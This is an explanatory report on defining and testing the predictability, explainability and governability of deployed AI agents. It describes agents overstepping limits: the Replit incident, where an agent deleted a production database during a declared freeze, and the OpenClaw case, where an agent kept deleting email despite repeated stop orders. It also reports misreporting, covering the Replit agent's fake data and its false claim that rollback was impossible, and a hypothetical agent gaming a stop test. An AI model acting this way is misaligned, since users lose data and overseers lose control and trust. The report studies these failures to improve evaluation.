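# Defining and measuring the predictability and governability of deployed AI agents

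## What the three properties mean and why accuracy does not measure them

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. It is built around a model, usually a large language model, which on its own only turns text into more text. The software around the model, called a scaffold, gives the model a task, carries out the tool calls in its output, returns the results and repeats the loop until the task ends or reaches a limit. One attempt at one task is a run, and the ordered record of the agent's actions during a run is its trajectory. For example, the trajectory of a shop's refund agent might be to look up an order, read the refund policy, issue a payment and write to the customer. A second run on the same request may produce a different trajectory, because most models generate text partly at random and because the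 order database may have changed.

People who build and study agents disagree about what counts as one. The definition in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) covers anything automated that senses its surroundings and "takes actions to achieve its goals", which arguably includes a thermostat. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses independent work on the user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. The disagreement has practical effects. In a user study the paper cites, some people hesitated to give an agent any instruction because they could not tell how far it would go. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of more than 40 experts, suggests treating agency as a matter of degree,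 then asking what a given system can do and how it can fail.

Developers mostly report an agent's accuracy (the share of test tasks it completes correctly) and sometimes its efficiency (the time, money or computation it uses per task). The shop's staff also want to know whether the agent will get a particular request right or a clerk should take it, which is a question of predictability. Explainability concerns whether the reason the agent gives for refusing a refund helps the clerk foresee the next refusal. Governability concerns whether anyone can stop the agent and get the money back if it starts paying the wrong people. All three terms have formal definitions.

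### The formal definitions and what they leave open

*What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page from ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), uses the vocabulary standard's definition of predictability as the property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". The committee adapted the phrase from an earlier document about personal data, replacing "individuals, owners, and operators" with "stakeholders", which in the standard includes everyone from the developer to the person affected by a decision. The definition therefore leaves open to whom the system is predictable. A developer with a million logged runs can make reliable assumptions that a new customer cannot. "Output" is also vague for an agent, because two runs may end in the same message to the customer after quite different actions.

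*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability more broadly, as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety, at any scale from a single query to the direction of the whole field. This definition has the advantage of making safety something to forecast alongside success. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes predictability from reliability, which concerns whether a system fails, since a system can fail predictably.

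The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines explainability as the property of expressing the important factors behind a result "in a way that humans can understand". A note adds that an explanation should answer the question "Why?" without having to argue that the system took the best course. The definition leaves open what the explanation is for. An auditor may want to reconstruct a past payment, while a clerk wants to know what the agent will do with the next request, and an explanation that satisfies the auditor may not help the clerk. A guide to software testing, also on the committee's page, defines explainability as a "level of understanding" of how the system reached its result, which makes it a property of the reader rather than the system. This second definition is easier to test, because an experimenter can ask readers to predict the agent's behaviour with and without its explanations and compare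 how often they are right.

The nearest ISO/IEC term to governability is controllability, which "allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning". The same vocabulary reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goal or domain of use without outside control, so an agent with a working stop button is not strictly autonomous. A later specification, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), sets two conditions for controllability. First, the system must show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act on it. A refund agent that shows nothing until the payments have gone out fails this condition, even if it obeys a pause command. Second, the system must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. An agent that displays its pending payments but ignores a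 pause command fails this one. The specification also classes uncertain states as unsafe, which is a strict rule for agents because their next step is often uncertain.

The specification deliberately does not presuppose who does the controlling, and says only that control should ideally pass to the controller within "reasonable" time limits. Other standards go further. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Kenner, 2026) describes the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 as tying controllability to avoiding harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". This identifies the controller and implies a deadline, but it also assumes an attentive driver. Shinde and colleagues, who work for a maker of self-driving trucks, therefore want to replace the driver's reaction with the vehicle's own ability to fall back to safety, and to add a separate measure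 of how well people outside can anticipate the vehicle. An agent left to work overnight raises the same difficulty, because the person the definition relies on is asleep. For AI systems in general, the software-quality glossary arc42 attributes the term "intervenability" to another ISO/IEC standard. It requires an operator to step in "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard", which is better but still doesn't specify a time limit.

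The number matters because agents act quickly. Suppose the refund agent starts issuing a bad payment every two seconds, and a supervisor takes one minute to notice and press stop. Thirty bad payments will have gone out, even if the stop works instantly.

### The military origin of "governable", and whether the principle still stands

The word "governable" comes from the US military. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). Under the fifth, as described in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the Department undertook to build AI that fulfils its intended functions and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who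 then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that there has to be a way to switch the system off. The adopted wording allows either a person or an automatic mechanism to do this. According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the recommendations behind the principles included systems that deactivate automatically when they begin to act in unintended ways.

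NATO followed with six principles in October 2021. Its definition of governability keeps the core of the American one, including disengagement and deactivation, and adds appropriate interaction between humans and machines. Neither definition sets a time limit.

It is unclear whether the American principles still stand. The 2020 announcement is now in a "historical collection" on the Pentagon's website, under a warning that its contents may be out of date. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that refers to "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Defense One (2026) noted that the ethics principles were conspicuously absent from the strategy, but that it did not explicitly rescind the long-stated preference for meaningful human control. In June Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of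 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would bind AI weapons to the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025" and require the Department to keep them public. The choice of a past date suggests he fears that someone will quietly change the principles.

In October, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covered the congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects do not always adhere closely to the Department's own guidelines, which suggests the guidelines still existed. CDAO's *Responsible AI* describes an office responsible for turning the principles into policy, tools and training. That office has meanwhile been rebranded, and *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts are asking for the public information it used to provide. Most likely, the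 Department has stopped publicizing the principles without formally repealing them.

Schiff's bill covers only weapons and is not law, but its wording is more specific than that of the 2020 principle, which refers to an "ability". The bill requires trained operators with clear procedures to terminate and disable every weapon function, a commander who is accountable for each engagement, and status feedback "in real time or near-real time". A tester could turn these requirements into pass-or-fail tests.

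### Two agents with the same accuracy

A hypothetical example shows why accuracy does not measure any of the three properties. Agents A and B attempt the same ten tasks at the same cost per run, and both succeed in 80% of runs. Agent A always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on the other two, while Agent B succeeds 80% of the time on every task.

A user with a record of past runs can give A the eight tasks it can do and keep the other two, and A will then never fail. The same record doesn't help with B, which fails one time in five on every task. If a business needs the same task done correctly five times in a row, A succeeds every time on its eight good tasks, while B succeeds with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%.

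The Brier score expresses the difference as a forecasting problem. It is the average squared gap between the probability an observer gave to success and what happened (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better and zero is perfect. An observer with the task-by-task record scores 0 when forecasting A's runs and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 when forecasting B's. An observer who has seen only the headline accuracy and says "80%" every time scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² for A, which is also 0.16. The same agent is therefore perfectly predictable to the first observer and no more predictable than B to the second. Both observers are well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they give match how often the agent succeeds. The second observer lacks discrimination, the ability to tell in advance which runs will fail.

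| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Five successes in five runs, on a task picked at random | 80% | 33% |
| All ten tasks right in a single pass | 0% | 11% |
| At least one success in three tries, on a task picked at random | 80% | 99% |
| Brier score, observer with a record for each task | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score, observer with the average only | 0.16 | 0.16 |
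| Halts when told to | No | Yes |

B is the better agent, despite being less predictable, when mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, as with code that is checked by tests. The user can run B again, and at least one of three tries succeeds 99% of the time, whereas rerunning A does not help with its two bad tasks. A is better for payments or deletions, where the first failure does the damage.

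Standard testing may well miss the difference. If a tester runs each task once, A scores eight out of ten, and B has about a 30% chance of getting the same score. Running the tasks again almost always reveals the difference, because A repeats its results exactly, whereas B has only about a 2% chance of matching its first results on all ten tasks. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that variation between runs is a signal, and that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable however good its average. Tabassi and colleagues agree that a single accuracy score cannot capture this variation. Researchers have since built suites around the idea, including one with twelve reliability metrics.

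The record covers only ten tasks, and users will eventually bring new ones. Suppose A's two failures both involve orders paid in a foreign currency. If A's explanations let users work that out, they can predict that A will fail on the next foreign order. Fluent explanations that never mention currency would not help users predict failures any better than the record alone.

The last row of the table separates governability from the rest. Suppose only B halts when told to. A is then more predictable but less governable. Users have to protect themselves by never giving A the wrong task, whereas they can watch B and stop it. A's users are safe as long as the tasks stay the same. But when the shop adopts a new payment system and A's old record stops applying, they can't predict what A will do and still can't stop it.

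### What a time horizon reports

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. If h is the model's horizon and t is the time a person needs for the task, the curve gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))). This is one half when t = h, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured in human working hours, and the model may take far less time, or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

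That record shows striking growth in capability, but it is little help in predicting how any particular run will go. The headline figure leaves out β, the steepness of the curve. If two models have the same horizon and each attempts a task a quarter as long, a model with β = 1 succeeds 88% of the time and one with β = 0.5 succeeds only 73% of the time. The curve also pools different tasks of similar length, so a 50% success rate on 27-hour tasks could mean that the model always completes half of them and never the rest, like A, or that it has a 50% chance of completing each one, like B. A failed run counts the same whether the agent stopped and reported that it was stuck or deleted the project. These omissions are not flaws in the measure, which METR designed to track capability, but a buyer would be wrong to conclude from a 27-hour horizon that an agent can be left alone for 27 hours.

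### From a concept to a pass mark

Turning a word like "governable" into a result that someone can act on takes four decisions, illustrated here with the refund agent. The first is to specify who must be able to govern the agent and how quickly, for example the duty supervisor within ten seconds. The second is to choose an observable quantity, such as the number of payments that leave the system more than ten seconds after the supervisor presses stop. The third is to choose a procedure. For example, testers could start several hundred runs on copies of real orders, press stop at random moments and count the late payments. The fourth is to set a threshold, such as late payments after fewer than 1% of stops, and decide what happens if the agent misses it.

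The threshold also determines how much testing is needed. If testers see no late payment in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing a rate under 1% therefore takes about 300 such trials, and under 0.1% about 3,000. Ten successful demonstrations in a sales meeting are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

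Tabassi and colleagues recommend borrowing the checks that psychology and medicine apply to their own measures, and each one raises a problem for this test. Construct validity is whether the number captures the concept. Counting late payments captures stopping, but governability also includes the supervisor's ability to recover the money. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole concept, and this one leaves out whether the supervisor would have noticed the problem. Predictive validity is whether the result forecasts behaviour in use, where orders are stranger than the test copies and the supervisor has other things to do. Tabassi and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A developer could train an agent that halts on the exact phrase in the test script but ignores "hang on, that's the wrong customer".

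Whoever bears the loss should choose the threshold, because the choice is a judgement about how much loss is acceptable. A shop whose agent pays out £20 at a time can accept a slower stop than a hospital whose agent edits prescriptions. El Filali and Bedar treat the threshold as the point where evaluation becomes control, because it ties a result to a decision to deploy, roll back or escalate. They also observe that regulators, including those who now impose legal duties of oversight, tend to require evaluation but let industry choose the metrics and pass marks. As a result, the company that sells or runs an agent often sets that agent's pass mark.

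It also matters what exactly has passed the test. Agent B "halts when told to", but that could describe three arrangements. The model may end its work when the word "stop" appears in its input. The scaffold may have a switch that cuts off the tools regardless of what the model produces next. Or the company may have someone on duty who watches the agent and has the authority to shut it down. The first is a property of the model, the second of the whole scaffolded system, and the third of the organisation running it. ISO/IEC's controllability specification is closest to the second, because it treats a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that does the AI work and one that controls it. It also warns that its sister standard on risk management uses "control" differently, to mean an organisation's ability to restrict risky activities.

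Each arrangement fails differently. A model that halts reliably in short conversations may miss a stop instruction in the middle of a long run. A hard switch works whatever the model does, but it can leave a payment half made, with the order marked as refunded and the customer still waiting for the money. The person on duty may be away. A test of one layer is therefore weak evidence about the others. Even within a layer, results often don't hold when the setup changes because, as El Filali and Bedar point out, prompt formats, settings and the surrounding software are all part of what a test measures. If the shop moves B's model to a new scaffold, it has to run the 300 stop trials again.

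## Two incidents in which an agent ignored instructions

The refund agent is hypothetical, but two real users have publicly described an agent breaking a rule they had given it. One user lost a database for about a day, and the other's agent kept deleting her email while she typed orders to stop. Both users had stated the rule in a chat, and nothing in the surrounding software enforced it.

### The Replit database, July 2025

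Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, used it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He spent more than 100 hours on the app over nine days and posted about it on X as he worked. According to The Stack, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

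TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* recounts that by 17 July he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He had also declared a "code and action freeze", under which the agent was to change nothing without his permission. As SaaStr notes in its own account, Replit had no setting that could enforce a freeze, so it depended on the model following the instruction.

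Lemkin seems to have been away when the agent deleted the database. According to Fast Company's report, excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he returned to the project and found the records gone. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he then asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said yes, in almost the same words, according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). It wrote that it had run the command "npm run db:push" without asking, despite a directive that read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". In such projects, this command usually changes a database's structure to match the code. The agent put the loss at 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

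The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. It gave this explanation afterwards, in reply to an accusing question, and nobody outside Replit can check it. A simpler possibility is that a command that would have done no lasting harm to a test copy hit the only copy of the data. At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live customer data, as the company acknowledged in a blog post carried by the aggregator PulseAugur. SaaStr admits that its team had not realised this.

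The agent's statements about recovery were worse than its account of the deletion. It told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. That explains why it did not have the correct answer, but not why it confidently gave a wrong one. SaaStr says the false claim nearly prevented the recovery.

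The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the agent broke the freeze again on 20 July, "seconds after" Lemkin posted that there was no way to enforce one.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes, most importantly separating the development database from the production database, which holds live data. On 1 August Replit (2025) gave the agent access to the company's documentation and redesigned the database screen to make the two databases easier to tell apart. It also launched a planning mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing its code. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it was a real freeze, since a user who switches back to building has no more protection than before.

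Separation is the strongest of these measures because it works whatever the model does. Under Replit's current rules, the agent cannot modify the production database and can usually read it only through a read-only copy. The agent can still delete a column from the development database, and publishing the app applies that change to the production database once the user approves it. Replit flags changes that could remove data, but this helps only if the user reads the warning. If the user doesn't, Replit's *Data recovery* offers a way to restore the production database to an earlier point, up to seven days back on the Core plan.

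Masad also promised a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened", as NDTV reported. Replit does not appear to have published one.

### The OpenClaw inbox, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran it on a Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts, in which she explained that it had sorted a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then pointed it at her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

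On 23 February Yue posted screenshots of what followed, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes on his blog. She asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. One contained a comment describing a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep, and another comment read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. In a later message to the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

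Yue blamed the lost instruction on compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces older messages with a summary when a conversation nears the limit of how much text the model can take in at once. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary left out her rule about waiting. The explanation is plausible because it accounts for the agent's weeks of good behaviour on an inbox too small to trigger compaction. Yue was not certain, however. Before the incident she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's configuration files, and she acknowledged that she might have missed one.

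SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the rule, it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This complicates the explanation that compaction removed the rule, though the agent may have recovered it from a file or learned it from her question. Anyone with access to her files could probably settle this by looking for the rule in the summary, since OpenClaw keeps both the full conversation and the summary on disk.

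Compaction can at most explain why the agent began deleting, not why three new orders failed to stop it, because OpenClaw keeps recent messages intact. More likely, the software did not recognise the messages as orders to stop. OpenClaw aborts a run when the user sends one of a fixed list of phrases, and someone told Yue on X, in a reply reproduced by PC Gamer, that a plain "stop" would have worked. Within about two days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list. The current list also includes "stop don't do anything", so it now covers all three of her messages. The release notes do not mention Yue, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Her orders probably reached the model as ordinary conversation or waited in a queue behind the work in progress.

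This repair is weaker than Replit's because the software still recognizes the stop phrase only when it is the whole message. A user who types "stop, those are my tax records" presumably still relies on the model to comply. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been enough, since Yue had asked only for suggestions.

### What a log of each run could have shown

A tester with full logs could have measured five things in each case: whether the agent followed the standing rule, how many actions it took after an order to stop, how long it took to halt, what share of the damage was reversed, and whether the agent's report matched the log. Researchers have since built formal tests for the second and third.

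| | Replit | OpenClaw | Would a task-success score show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule kept | No, and broken again on 20 July | No | Only if passing the task requires keeping the rule |
| Actions after the stop order | No stop order during the deletion | Several commands, total unknown | No |
| Time to halt | Does not apply | More than a minute | No |
| Share of damage reversed | Apparently all | Unclear | No |
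| Agent's report agrees with the log | Right about the deletion, wrong about recovery | Unchecked | No |

Yue's screenshots give only a lower bound on the time to halt. Her first order is stamped 6:01 and her last 6:03, so at least a minute passed between them, but no screenshot shows when she reached the computer. A real agent can do far more damage in a minute than the refund agent did with its thirty bad payments. Later in 2026 a coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

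The last row needs some care in Replit's case. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, as it confessed, but its claim to have destroyed "months of work" is hard to reconcile with a nine-day project. An agent that readily admits fault can still be wrong about the facts, so the truthfulness of its reports needs a separate test.

A task-success score would have missed nearly all of this. Lemkin wanted a working app, and a tester who checked the app after the rollback could have recorded a pass. In Yue's case, the agent did well if the tester defines success as clearing the old mail from the inbox. It failed if success means producing a list of suggestions and leaving the mailbox untouched, but the score would not show how many messages it deleted.

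### What incident reports can and cannot establish

One well-supported incident is enough to show that a failure is possible. The July 2025 incident showed that a written freeze could not be relied on at Replit, and it led the company to a design fault it could fix. Estimating how often such failures happen also requires the total number of runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. If those cases came from a million runs, the rate would be about 0.02%, but if they came from ten thousand, it would be about 2%.

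Yue's weeks of success don't establish the breach rate either. If she ran the agent once a day for three weeks without a breach, those 21 runs would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true breach rate as high as 13%. And if the test inbox never triggered compaction, no number of runs on it could have revealed the problem.

Controlled tests can give a failure rate because researchers know the total number of runs. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found in October 2026 that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. That rate applies to the tasks the researchers chose, which may lead agents to overstep more or less often than everyday work does, so it isn't the chance that another user will have an incident like Yue's.

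The cases that reach the public are also unusual. Lemkin was already posting daily to a large audience. Yue's job is to keep AI under control, and that irony made her the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, according to Fortune (2026). A shopkeeper who lost the same emails would probably have told a few friends. Breaches that nobody notices go unrecorded, as do most of those that a backup quickly fixes. Severe losses probably attract more attention. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, describes one such loss.

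Most of the people describing these events also have something at stake. Masad was defending a product, and Cyera sells protection against the damage it counts. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Accounts also differ on the details. SaaStr says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters against changing code during the freeze. The Register quotes the same eleven warnings from a video in which he was also complaining about made-up data, so it isn't clear what he was forbidding. Fortune (2025) credits him with recovering the data, while Fast Company credits Replit. There is even less evidence for the OpenClaw case, since nearly all of it comes from Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer's writer wondered whether the story was real.

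Incident databases inherit these problems and can add new ones. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a summary written by AI, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that it tried to delete them. The heading in AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*, which covers the Replit incident, refers to "Loss of Production Data", although the rollback worked. Counting severe losses from such headings would give the wrong total.

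Incidents are more useful for suggesting what to test. If Yue's explanation is right, an agent will break a standing rule more often after compaction. A tester could give an agent the same rule in several hundred runs, half with a small inbox and half with one large enough to trigger compaction. The tester would then count how often the summary omits the rule and how often the agent deletes without asking. If the agent still deletes without asking when the summary includes the rule, something other than a missing rule is causing those deletions.

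## Twelve metrics for agent reliability and what they found

In early 2025 an OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without waiting for its user to confirm. A year earlier, a New York City chatbot had advised businesses to break the law. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) group both cases with the Replit deletion because all three systems had looked capable in internal tests. They blame the habit of testing for little besides average success. They propose twelve metrics to report alongside accuracy and use them to compare 15 models.

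### Four demands from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton surveyed standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars, railways and industrial processes, and found four recurring demands. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, as American regulators require of flight-critical software. Robustness means degrading gradually when conditions change, which is why aviation rules require testing sensors in extreme temperatures and vibration. Predictability means recognising when failure is likely, and nuclear regulators model thousands of possible failures in advance. Safety means limiting the harm when something fails, and the target in aviation is no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

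"Predictability" and "safety" have narrower meanings here than in ordinary use. "Predictability" refers to how well the agent itself judges its own chances of success. "Safety" covers the damage an agent does while attempting legitimate tasks, but not hostile attacks or the agent's values.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this for agents, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet or under what conditions it will work. They call their metrics a working operationalization, so a reliability score of 0.87 is not a probability and cannot be compared with the aviation target.

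### The two benchmarks and their faults

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest dates from May 2026. Each attempted two sets of tasks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that people usually find easy but take several steps, such as browsing the web, opening a file and running a calculation. Software marks an answer correct only if it matches the reference answer, ignoring small formatting differences. The τ-bench tasks are close to the refund agent's job: the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

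Rabanser and colleagues planned five ordinary runs of every task. They then reworded each task five ways, made tool calls fail at random, and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was and used an AI judge to check the log for broken rules.

Both benchmarks had faults that could distort the results. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 verified ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public website for the results, lists three ways the GAIA setup leaked its answers. Each question was stored in the same file as its answer, in a folder the agent could open. File paths included the benchmark's name, and agents often went straight to websites that host copies of the answers.

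Princeton has since removed the answers, hidden the name and blocked the common copies. Leaks like these can raise consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer gets it right every time. The same audit found that a missing software import had made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. This lowered its accuracy but made it perfectly consistent on those tasks.

One remaining limitation is that each benchmark uses only one scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research, Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists the model's accuracy as 33% with the general-purpose scaffold used for GAIA and 42% with CORE-Agent. Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. According to Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, graders also fixed a few errors by hand, which may explain part of the gap. If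 a new scaffold can double a model's accuracy, it could easily change its consistency too, so the scores below describe a model in one particular scaffold.

### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the score for the task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Agent A, which always passes eight tasks and always fails two, scores 1. Agent B, which succeeds 80% of the time on every task, scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

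Agent research commonly uses two simpler measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a single task. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, or p^k. With five runs, A gets 80% on both measures, while B gets 99.97% on pass@5 and 33% on pass^5. Pass@k therefore suits work that is easy to check, such as code with tests, and pass^k suits payments.

With only a few runs, squaring an agent's observed success rate overestimates pass^2 on average. Counting the pairs of runs in which both succeed avoids this bias. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate is 60%, compared with 64% from squaring the observed 80%.

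Rabanser and colleagues found that agents that can solve a task often don't solve it on every attempt, and that newer models are only slightly more consistent. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku answers 12.9% of questions correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash answers 79.2%, yet both score 0.84 for outcome consistency. The table compares three models on τ-bench, using Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages.

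| τ-bench, 26 verified tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks with mixed results (calculated) | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Runs that broke a rule | 64% | 5% | 6% |

The number of mixed tasks can be calculated from the other figures, which appear to come from three runs per task instead of the planned five. The three accuracies equal 16, 47 and 62 successes out of 78, the total for three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would total 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to any of these percentages. With three runs, a mixed task always scores 1/9, so each consistency score corresponds to one number of mixed tasks.

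Accuracy almost quadrupled from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, while the number of mixed tasks fell from seven to five out of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 equals the share of mixed tasks, so it narrowed only from 27 percentage points to 19.

Running each task only a few times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will quite often succeed three times in a row, and then gets a perfect score for that task. B's true value is 0.36, but on average it would score 0.49 with five runs and 0.57 with three. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but would average 0.33 with three runs.

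This bias is a side effect of a correction. The original formula divided an estimate of the variance between runs by p(1 − p) and subtracted the result from one. The estimate included a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, so with five runs the ratio was always 1.25 unless all the runs agreed. This made the score negative, and the software raised negative scores to zero. Four successes out of five therefore scored zero, the same as an even split. Four readers of the preprint pointed out the mistake, and Princeton adopted the present formula, which describes the observed runs without estimating what further runs would show. Princeton's *Methodology* page still shows the old version.

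Rabanser and colleagues set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models do not offer this setting, so they ran with their defaults. Some of the difference between reasoning models and the others may therefore come from the settings. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that companies that use a higher temperature to get better answers may see less consistency than these scores suggest.

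#### Actions and costs

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes, so the suite has two measures of how similar the routes are. The distributional measure compares how often each type of action occurs. For every pair of runs, the software calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two mixes of actions, which is zero when the mixes are identical, then subtracts the average from 1. The sequential measure counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other's and divides by the length of the longer list. It also averages over all pairs and subtracts the result from 1.

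Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy, pays the refund and writes to the customer. On the next request it looks up the order, pays the refund, reads the policy and writes to the customer. The mix of actions is the same, so the distributional score is 1. Turning one list into the other takes two changes out of four, so the sequential score is 0.5. The difference would matter to a manager because in the second run the agent paid before reading the policy.

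Across repeated runs, agents in the study are more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order they take them. On GAIA, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.82 for mix and 0.61 for order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and take it as a sign of limited planning. That inference may be too strong, because repeating the same order is stricter than repeating the same mix, so some gap is likely even in an agent that plans well. The order of two lookups also often makes no difference.

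Resource consistency measures how much an agent's cost, time and number of calls vary between runs. For each resource, the software divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. The score is e^(−v), where v is the average of these ratios. If v is one third, the score is 0.72. Scores are lower on GAIA, where one run may find a fact on the first page it opens and another may visit ten websites. The measure includes delays for each call, so a busy server can lower an agent's score. The paper's appendix describes using only successful runs, whereas Princeton describes using all of them, so it is unclear which runs count.

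### Robustness

Each robustness score is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75. The suite applies this ratio to faults, changes in the environment and reworded instructions. Agents A and B have no robustness score because the example doesn't alter their conditions.

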